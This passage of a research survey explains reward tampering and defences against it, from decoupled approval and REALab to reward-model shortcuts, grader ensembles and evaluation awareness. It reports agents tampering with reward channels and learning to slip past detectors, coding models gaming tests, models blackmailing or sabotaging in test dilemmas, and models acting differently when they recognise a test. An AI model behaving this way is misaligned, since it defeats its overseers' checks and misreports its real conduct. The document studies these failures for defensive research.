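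Everitt and colleagues compared three sources of decoupled feedback. A supervisor can give occasional careful evaluations while the robot is in the laboratory, which is a safe state. Stories can describe any situation and reach the agent almost anywhere, so they provide many observers, although an agent might find a place where it hears only stories about its own greatness. Watching a person act is less reliable, because each action mostly reveals the value of states a few steps away. If the agent misperceives the person's actions in one state, it may have no evidence from elsewhere to correct the error. Combining several sources is probably safest.

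### Quantilization

For agents without such feedback, Everitt and colleagues considered *quantilization*, which limits how hard an agent pursues observed reward. The agent visits all the states, then picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. If a fraction ε of the states is corrupt, a threshold of 1 − √ε keeps the average regret per step at or below

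1 − (1 − √ε)².

If one of 1,000 states is corrupt, the threshold is about 0.968. At least 32 states reach it, so the chance of choosing the corrupt one is at most about 3%, and the regret is at most about 0.06. An agent that always chose the highest observed reward could have a regret close to 1. If a tenth of the states were corrupt, the bound on regret would rise to 0.53.

This assumes that good states are common and far outnumber corrupt ones. At least half the states must have a reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more, and so on. On a hard task, corrupt states may outnumber good ones. If three plans keep the diamond safe and 300 only produce a convincing picture of it, a random choice among them protects the diamond about 1% of the time.

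### Rating an action the system did not take

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, adapted decoupling to neural networks. Their method uses *approval*, a supervisor's rating of an action that takes its long-term consequences into account. Each step of training works as follows:

1. The policy draws an action *a* and, independently, a query *k* from the same probabilities.
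2. The system carries out *a*, and the supervisor rates *k*.
3. The rating returns through a channel that *a* may have corrupted.
4. Training makes *k* more or less likely according to the rating that arrives. It doesn't use the rating to change the probability of *a*.

Training is also *myopic*, meaning that it ignores later ratings, since each rating already takes the future into account.

To see why the separation helps, suppose that guarding the diamond deserves a rating of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 5 to the rating received at that step. The policy currently chooses each action half the time.

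| What the supervisor rates | Average rating of guarding | Average rating of tampering |
|---|---|---|
| The action taken | 1 | 5 |
| An independent query | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| An independent query, when tampering raises only ratings of tampering | 1 | 2.5 |

When the supervisor rates the action taken, tampering always benefits from the corruption it causes. With an independent query, the corruption raises the averages for both tampering and guarding by 2.5, so guarding still leads by 1.

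The general argument is short. If *c* is the amount added to the rating and doesn't depend on the query, its average contribution to the change in the policy's weights is

E[*c* · ∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = E[*c*] · E[∇ log π(*k* | *s*)] = 0.

The first step holds because the system draws the action and the query independently. The second holds because raising the probability of some queries must lower that of others, which makes the average gradient zero.

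In the last row of the table, an action raises only its own ratings, which the researchers call *self-aggrandizing*, and guarding no longer has a higher average rating than tampering. But if the policy tampered only 10% of the time, the average rating of tampering would be 0.5, and guarding would still be rated higher. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can work in such cases if tampering starts out rare enough, but they did not prove it.

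### A reward made of blocks

*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) presents a simulated world for testing methods like this. In most simulators, the agent's actions can't affect the channel that delivers its reward. REALab stores the reward in the distance between two blocks on the floor, and the agent can push, carry or throw them. Moving one block corrupts the reading for a single step, while moving the other corrupts all later readings.

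In the main task, an agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. The researchers measured each agent's true score separately. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the correct value by more than 10.

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
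|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, reward from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, secure reward | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with a secure reward gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is a reasonable estimate of accidental tampering. Decoupled approval had the same rate. In a second version of the method, based on Q-learning, decoupling reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. All the results are averages over two training runs.

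Most of the improvement over ordinary training came from myopic approval, before decoupling was added. Agents trained this way had no reason to look for the blocks, but they threw or carried blocks they came across while gathering apples. Decoupling removed most of this remaining tampering.

The ratings, however, came from a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so the experiment shows how to keep good ratings from being corrupted before they reach the learner, but not how to obtain them. A human supervisor would also have to judge actions the system never took, which can be harder than judging what happened. Uesato and colleagues leave open whether an agent might still tamper in new situations after training.

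*MONA*, whose camera-blocking gridworld appeared earlier, also uses myopic training with far-sighted approval. It adds the rule that approval must not depend on the observed results of an action, because the agent may have manipulated them. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. With MONA, it earned less measured reward, but its programs did much better on tests it had not written. The method does not prevent tricks that take a single step, and it gives up good plans that the overseer can't recognize as good.

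### A fraud flag that later disappears

In the Arbital entry on environmental goals, Yudkowsky proposes using trusted feedback only temporarily. Designers repeatedly widen the agent's range of actions, each time opening an easier way to get the reward *R* without achieving the outcome. At first, the agent also receives a second signal, *Q*, when it has obtained a reward fraudulently. The designers then switch *Q* off and continue to widen the range. In the vault, *Q* might flag pictures on the lens and loose camera cables, but be off by the time the agent can reach the register's wiring.

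The designers want the agent to learn a general lesson, either to leave the reward alone or to pursue the outcome that the reward once indicated. The test is realistic only if the agent eventually becomes able to interfere with *Q* as well, because the designers wouldn't have a perfectly secure signal with a very capable system.

The rule "get a high reward without a flag" fits every example in the first phase but favors fraud once the flags stop. If training then kept reinforcing *R* as before, it would also teach the agent to repeat any successful fraud. The entry says that the algorithm should change when the flags stop, but not how.

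Yudkowsky himself worried that the agent might learn not to tamper with the reward but still do nothing if somebody else interfered with the button. He still thought the idea was worth trying, and noted that nobody had tried it. No published experiment appears to have carried out the whole procedure since.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models an arithmetic puzzle and write access to both the puzzle file and the program that checks the answer. Models that learned to cheat on this task also cheated on other programming problems, so a habit of tampering can carry over to new situations. For the proposal to work, a habit of avoiding tampering must carry over in the same way and last as the range of possible actions widens step by step. The range did not widen in this study.

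A flag also has to remain accurate while the system learns to avoid it. *HACKTRACE* (2026) penalized a coding model whenever a simple detector, based on the words in the model's files, flagged possible cheating. Among solutions that passed the tests, the share that cheated rose from 5.6% early in training to 46% later, when the detector usually rated honest solutions as more suspicious than cheating ones. With a stronger detector, the later share was 1.5%.

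The detector in the REALab experiment failed in a similar way. It caught every case of tampering by an agent that had not trained against it, but an agent that did train against it learned to move the two blocks alternately, a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

### From cases people can check to cases they cannot

Trusted feedback can deter tampering even on nights when nobody checks, if the system can't predict the checks. Suppose guarding earns 0.9, while putting up a picture earns 1 when nobody checks, because it takes no effort and always fools the camera. The designers open the vault on a random share *t* of nights and base the reward on what they find. If a discovered fake earns 0, the picture earns 1 − *t* on average, so guarding is better once *t* exceeds 10%. If a discovered fake earns −9 instead, checking just over 1% of nights is enough.

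More inspections won't deter a system from producing fakes that inspectors can't recognize. For those cases, the designers depend on how the system generalizes from what people can check. The trusted examples in the tampering datasets had the same limit, because they were code built from simple actions and did not include the more elaborate tricks.

Some results on this kind of generalization are encouraging. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a method that uses no trusted labels. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and that a model can predict from one another, then trains the model on them. On standard tests of truthfulness and school mathematics, this worked as well as training on correct labels. The idea is that a pretrained model already has a concept of a correct answer, and training only has to elicit it. If so, a few trusted cases might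 be enough to select that concept.

Other experiments give reasons for caution. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, sorted the questions in six datasets into ten groups by difficulty, based on how thousands of language models had done on them. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Gains were largest in neighbouring groups and shrank as the gap in difficulty grew. When the gap was large, training sometimes made the models worse.

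Earlier studies had found that easy examples could be nearly as useful as hard ones. Those studies mostly used human measures of difficulty, which turned out to have little relation to how difficult examples are for models. But trusted feedback depends on whether people can check a case, and neither measure captures that exactly. The training groups in four of the six datasets also had fewer than 140 examples, which may have limited what the models could learn.

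The kind of difference between training and test cases matters as well as its size. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) found that training on small problems usually helped with larger ones written in the same form. When the form changed, the benefit was close to zero or negative, although training in two stages recovered much of it. By analogy, a system that learned from simple pictures on the lens might cope with better pictures but not with a corrupted relay.

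Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested more directly whether training on easy cases carries over to hard ones. In one method, they trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, where the truth is obvious, then used it to judge harder material. They compared this with methods that use only unlabeled hard cases, and with combinations of the two.

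None of the methods worked reliably. Adding a remark that someone agreed with a randomly chosen solution to a mathematics problem lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. On political statements, nearly all the methods tracked the speaker's political leaning more closely than factual accuracy, even with a prompt about accuracy. The easy examples, which were about numbers, could not rule out political leaning as a proxy because they contained no politics.

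Trusted examples had one clear advantage in a test of telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. The methods that learned from unlabeled commands did poorly when 99% or more of those commands were safe, but the probe trained on number comparisons did not depend on that mixture. It ranked a malicious command as more suspicious than a safe one 87% of the time with a 70-billion-parameter model, but only 67% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter model. Combining trusted easy cases with unlabeled hard ones helped in some tests but not in others. Canavan and colleagues warn that designers might not notice such failures in practice, because they would have no correct answers to compare with.

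Few studies have combined a trusted subset with several unreliable measurements. The work on the tampering datasets did this with fixed examples, and the arithmetic experiment did it with reinforcement learning, by alternating a faulty checker with a correct one. But the correct checker could judge every answer, so the models never had to generalize to cases it couldn't check. No published experiment appears to have run a fuller test, in which an agent is given deliberately varied sensors and a small share of trusted rewards, then offered a way of tampering that the trusted cases never covered.

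## Varied tasks and graders for language models

Developers measure a language model's success differently from a robot's. Developers who want working code reward the model when its program passes a suite of tests. Those who want good advice often use a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Others have a second language model grade the answer, sometimes against a *rubric*, a list of points that a good answer should contain.

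All of these graders fill in the register, so switching between them varies the reward channel. Rewording a task or changing its setting varies the world and the observation channel. Text is easy to vary, since a language model can rewrite an answer in seconds, but no simulator supplies the true outcome, such as whether a piece of advice was good.

### What reward models pick up

A reward model gives each answer *y* to a prompt *x* a score *R*(*x*, *y*). Under the usual *Bradley–Terry model*, the probability that a person prefers answer *y*₁ to answer *y*₂ is

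σ(*R*(*x*, *y*₁) − *R*(*x*, *y*₂)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difference between the scores is the *margin*. A margin of 0 means a 50% chance, and a margin of 3 means 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people made as probable as possible.

If the better answers in the data are usually longer or contain more bullet points, those features predict people's choices too, just as colour predicted the label in Colored MNIST. A language model trained on the resulting scores can make its answers longer and add bullet points, which is much easier than being right more often.

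*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) calls a reward model unstable on a pair of answers if some change that preserves their meaning reverses the model's preference. The researchers looked for the cause in the model's internal activity, using sparse autoencoders to break that activity down into more interpretable features.

### Teaching a reward model what to ignore

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds two kinds of artificial comparison to the training data. The method starts from a list of attributes that ought to determine quality, such as accuracy, and then

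1. uses a language model to create pairs of answers that differ mainly in one of these attributes;
2. takes two answers to the same question, attaches both to an unrelated question, and labels the pair a tie.

The first kind of pair teaches the reward model what matters. But a rewrite intended to change only accuracy may also change length or formatting, and the reward model could learn from those changes instead. The ties are meant to correct this. Neither answer in a tie addresses the unrelated question, so any difference in their scores must come from something like style.

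Some made-up numbers show the effect. Let *a* be 1 if an answer is accurate for the question asked and 0 otherwise, let *b* be 1 if it has bullet points and 0 otherwise, and let the score be *ua* + *vb*. Suppose that in the original data the accurate answer always has bullet points and the inaccurate one never does. The accurate answer then always wins by a margin of *u* + *v*, so the data cannot distinguish the two reward models in the table.

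| Comparison | *u* = 1, *v* = 2 | *u* = 3, *v* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate with bullets preferred to inaccurate without | 95% | 95% |
| Accurate without bullets preferred to inaccurate with | 27% | 95% |
| Loss on a tie between answers that differ only in bullets | 1.13 | 0.69 |

The loss on a tie counts each answer as preferred half the time, so it is lowest, at log 2 ≈ 0.69, when the margin is zero. The second reward model therefore has a lower loss on the ties, but not on the original comparisons.

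Unlike retraining on balanced data, this method doesn't require anyone to anticipate specific irrelevant features, such as bullet points, because the two answers can differ in any number of irrelevant ways at once. Someone still has to list the features that should matter, but that is often easier.

However, a more flexible reward model could satisfy every tie by learning to give credit for bullet points only when an answer is on topic. It would still prefer an inaccurate answer with bullets to an accurate one without them. The first kind of pair reduces this problem by raising the weight on accuracy. If *u* rose to 3 while on-topic bullets were still worth 2, the accurate answer would win 73% of the time. Ties between on-topic answers that differ only in formatting would address the problem directly, but someone would again have to think of formatting.

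In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) change the weights of the existing comparisons. During training, they make meaning-preserving changes to the answers and record how far the current reward model's margin moves and whether its preference flips. Comparisons that are sensitive to these changes count for less, and their weights can change as the reward model does. The researchers report consistent gains in robustness. Lowering a comparison's weight reduces a bad influence but adds no information, so the method presumably needs some comparisons in which the shortcut doesn't help.

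*Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) handles several shortcuts at once. Its method, PRISM, represents each shortcut as a group of transformations, such as making an answer longer or changing its tone. PRISM measures the similarity of two answers by averaging over all the versions of each that these transformations can produce, so the result does not depend on which version it receives. The exact average is impractical to compute, so PRISM approximates it with random features. The method works much like data augmentation in image recognition, and it covers only the transformations that its designers include.

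As with the glass copy in the vault, none of these three methods helps if a wrong answer convinces every rater, whatever the answer's format.

### Several reward models at once

A designer can also train several reward models and combine their scores, which is like installing several cameras. Two 2023 studies tested how well such *ensembles* prevent *overoptimization*, in which the reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls.

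*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) used a larger "gold" reward model in place of human judgment and trained smaller models to imitate it. The researchers compared three ways of combining the smaller models' scores. The table applies each method to three invented answers, with a weight of 1 on the variance.

| | Honest answer | Trick that fools two models | Trick that fools all three |
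|---|---|---|---|
| Individual scores | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 1, 1, 0.2 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Mean | 0.70 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Mean minus variance | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.00 |
| Lowest score | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Choosing one reward model at random for each answer would give the same average reward as taking the mean of all the models' scores, so a trick can still raise the reward if it works on enough of them. If the lowest score is used instead, a trick has to work on every model, but a good answer must also satisfy every model. If five models each wrongly reject 10% of good answers, independently, only 59% of good answers pass all five.

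The researchers first tested *best-of-n* selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of many answers from a language model, using up to 12,500 answers per prompt. They found no overoptimization with the two cautious methods, the lowest score and the mean minus variance, but did find it with the plain mean when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, but eliminating it also required a small *KL penalty*, which discourages the language model from moving far from its starting point.

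*Helping or Herding?* (2023) reported less encouraging results from comparing ensembles whose members were pretrained separately with ensembles whose members shared their pretraining and differed only in the final stage of training. Separate pretraining gave better results at a given distance from the starting model, as scored by a separate automatic evaluator. Neither kind eliminated the problem, because all the members shared some errors. Related training data and similar networks can produce the same mistakes, however many members there are.

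This makes the result of *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) a little surprising. Its reward model was a single network with three separate final layers, so the ensemble members shared nearly all their parameters. It still clearly improved on a single reward model and did about as well as a full ensemble of three, with one pass through the data instead of three. However, the gold model came from the same family of networks as the ensemble, so the test may have missed mistakes common to that family.

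*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) separates the kinds of error involved. In simplified notation, judge *m* gives response *y* to prompt *x* the score

*q*(*x*, *y*) + *o*(*x*) + *h*(*x*, *y*) + *e*ₘ(*x*, *y*).

Here *q* is the true quality. The offset *o* raises or lowers the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect their ranking. The shared error *h* depends on the response but is the same for every judge, while *e*ₘ is specific to one judge. Averaging over many judges makes *e*ₘ negligible but leaves *h* unchanged.

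Suppose that *e*ₘ and *h* are Gaussian, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. The total error then has a standard deviation of 1.12 with one judge, 0.71 with four and 0.56 with sixteen, and it never drops below 0.5. Even with infinitely many judges, the top score among 100 equally good responses would be about 1.25 too high on average, and the top score among 10,000 would be about 1.9 too high. Choosing from more responses therefore favors larger shared errors. The judges' disagreement can't be used to detect this, because it reflects only *e*ₘ.

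Measuring how often pairs of judges fail together also doesn't establish how often all of them do, according to concurrent work that the 2026 paper cites. That rate is what matters when a system searches for answers that fool every judge. If each of three judges is wrong in 10% of cases, and each pair is wrong together in 1%, all three could be wrong together in 1% of cases or in none.

### Changing the tests and graders during training

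In coding tasks, designers can replace the test cases. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) is a benchmark in which coding agents build on their own earlier work. The test cases used for grading are hidden. For optimization tasks, the grader generates new inputs at grading time and uses different inputs for the correctness and speed checks, so a program can't pass the speed check by storing results from the correctness check. The grader also rebuilds the program from its source code and gives zero reward if some tests fail to run. The developers attacked the graders while building them to find weaknesses.

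Fresh inputs are good at catching programs that handle only some cases. A program that is right on 90% of possible inputs passes 20 independent random tests 12% of the time and 50 tests only 0.5% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the tests cover the inputs that matter. *EvilGenie* (2025), which used held-out tests to detect cheating by coding agents, found three cases where they did not. The agent's program used a rule of thumb that passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the test cases were poorly distributed, but it did not solve the problem in general. The two sets of tests shared a flaw, just as reward models with the same pretraining share errors.

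*The Verification Horizon* (2026) reports a related limit. The researchers removed known shortcuts from coding environments before training, such as leaked solutions and tests that the agent could edit, but agents can discover new shortcuts as they improve. The researchers therefore added a monitor that checks which information an agent used and lowers the reward for suspicious successes. This makes the monitor part of the reward channel, and results with the weak detector in *HACKTRACE* show that training against a monitor can make cheating harder to detect.

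The closest experiment on graders that are language models is *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trained policies with either a weak or a strong grader and checked both with a separate reference panel. Before training, the weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, had agreed with the panel's majority 76 to 82% of the time, and the strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, 92%. With the weak grader, reward clearly diverged from the panel's verdict. That policy peaked at a score of 0.293 after 200 steps, while the policy trained with the strong grader was still improving at the final checkpoint, where it scored 0.316.

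The panel still considered 15 to 21% of the strong grader's newly given credits wrong in medicine and 19 to 28% in science, but these shares did not rise during training. Exploitation was lower here because of better measurement rather than varied measurement. The panel can't reveal errors that it shares with the strong grader.

A peak followed by a decline is what one would expect when a grader has a weakness that the model rarely exploits at first. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies mathematically when training raises the reward from an imperfect checker while lowering correctness. A small calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model's answers are of three kinds:

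- correct answers, 20% of the total at first, which pass the grader 90% of the time;
- exploits, 1% at first, which are wrong but always pass;
- other wrong answers, which never pass.

Suppose also that each kind becomes more common at a rate proportional to the difference between its average reward and the overall average. Correct answers then increase until the overall average reaches 0.9, when they make up about 90% of the total. After that, their reward is below average, so they decline. By the time they fall to 50%, nearly all the rest are exploits and the average reward has risen to 0.95. The average reward rises throughout, so the decline shows up only under a grader that the exploit does not fool.

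Suppose that training picks one of two graders at random for each answer, and the exploit fools only one of them. The exploit's average reward falls to 0.5. It can still become more common at first, while the average reward across all answers is below 0.5, but it dies out once that average rises above 0.5. As with the three sensors in the vault, this deterrent fails if the model can tell which grader is in use.

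A language model can often guess what kind of grader will score its answer. A request to put the final answer in a particular format suggests a program that compares it with an answer key, while an open question about health suggests a reward model or a rubric. If each kind of task always has the same kind of grader, training with many graders may not stop a model from learning to exploit each one separately. Designers would have to use different graders for the same task and remove clues about which one will be used.

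No published experiment appears to vary tasks and graders during reinforcement learning and then test whether the model learned the task or learned to recognize the grader. The two closest results suggest different answers. When Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a correct one, models recovered much of the accuracy lost to the faulty one. When Højmark and colleagues changed what a model believed about its grader, the model acted on that belief, and did so more strongly late in training.

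### How far varied training carries over

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied how alignment training generalizes. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude on fictional dilemmas in which it could pursue a goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in the test, averaged over the three scenarios. A token is a word or part of a word.

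| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | 3% |
| The same, more examples | about 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the AI only gives advice, so the training data look quite different from the test. Training on them worked about as well as training on 28 times as much data that resembled the test.

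The difference was larger outside the test. Training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, while the model that trained on advice had the best overall score in an older version of such an audit. The pattern also appeared in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test and almost never resorted to blackmail there. In situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas, though the two models also differed in other ways. Kutasov and colleagues consider training on test-like cases risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

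The success of the advice data evidently depended a great deal on the quality of the reasoning in the examples, not just on the variety of subjects. The researchers produced the data in several steps, and in the last they had Claude rewrite each response to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. When they left out that step but kept the same dilemmas, misbehaviour rose from 1% to 19%.

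One experiment by Kutasov and colleagues is closer to domain randomization. The original training environments mostly contained a harmful request and little else. The researchers left the requests unchanged but added more varied background instructions and descriptions of tools, which the model never needed. With these environments in the training mixture, scores on the test dilemmas improved slightly but significantly faster during reinforcement learning. The test also includes tools, so part of this gain may come from closer resemblance to the test rather than from variety.

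They write that their methods would not reduce the risk of a model learning to exploit its reward in environments that encourage doing so, and that developers still need rewards consistent with the constitution.

What a model learns before alignment training can also determine how it generalizes. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about their intended values, then gave them identical alignment training. Models trained on different documents generalized to different values. The alignment examples fit more than one set of values, much as ordinary nights in the vault fit more than one goal, and the earlier documents influenced which set the model adopted. This suggests a way to influence which goal a model learns when varied examples still fit several, though the method worked through text about values and not through the reward.

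Opinions differ on how general such successes are. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more positive in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, where they had AI agents develop training methods against ten measurable failures, such as deception and sycophancy. Each agent optimized several safety benchmarks at once, and the best methods also worked on a benchmark left out of training, in audits with longer conversations and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Both views could be right if training against a well-defined failure carries over to other tests of that failure, but not to a model's character as a whole.

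### When a model recognizes a test

A model trained in varied situations can learn to behave well in tests instead of learning to pursue the intended outcome. This can happen if the model can tell that the situations are artificial, because training then gives it no reason to behave well elsewhere. Rosenfeld and colleagues' contrived predictor similarly behaved well only near its training environments. A language model would more easily learn to behave well only in tests if it already had a concept of being tested.

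Current models have a concept of being tested. *'I think you're testing me'* (Nolan, 2025) reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognized when it was being tested. The same model had trained on dilemmas resembling the test, but neither source shows that this training caused the recognition.

Signs of evaluation awareness have since become more common. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples from an evaluation by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. The rate for the older GPT-5.5 was 27.7% at the same level of effort. At the highest level of effort, GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6%. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed even more signs of evaluation awareness, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of that model's system card.

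GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in only 17 of 10,000 runs of one of Apollo's tests, while an earlier OpenAI model did so in 36 of 100. Apollo considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about the model's alignment, because the model often recognized that it was being tested and because the time available for testing was short. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of the situations it takes to be real and in none that it takes to be tests. If it recognizes nine tests in ten, it will misbehave in only 1% of tests.

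Models recognize tests more often than they say so in writing. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, developed a method that translates a model's internal activity into sentences. It trains one network to describe the activity and another to reconstruct the activity from the description. Applied to Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the method found cases in which the model internally represented the situation as a test without saying so. Written reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

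A model may recognize a test without behaving differently because of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra frequently considered whether its environment was simulated, sometimes correctly pointing out inaccuracies, but could not yet tell how far this influenced the model's actions. The institute also notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies had incorrectly stated that parts of their environment were simulated before acting outside their permitted scope. If varied training teaches a model that strange situations are usually simulations, the model may make the same mistake in a strange but real situation.
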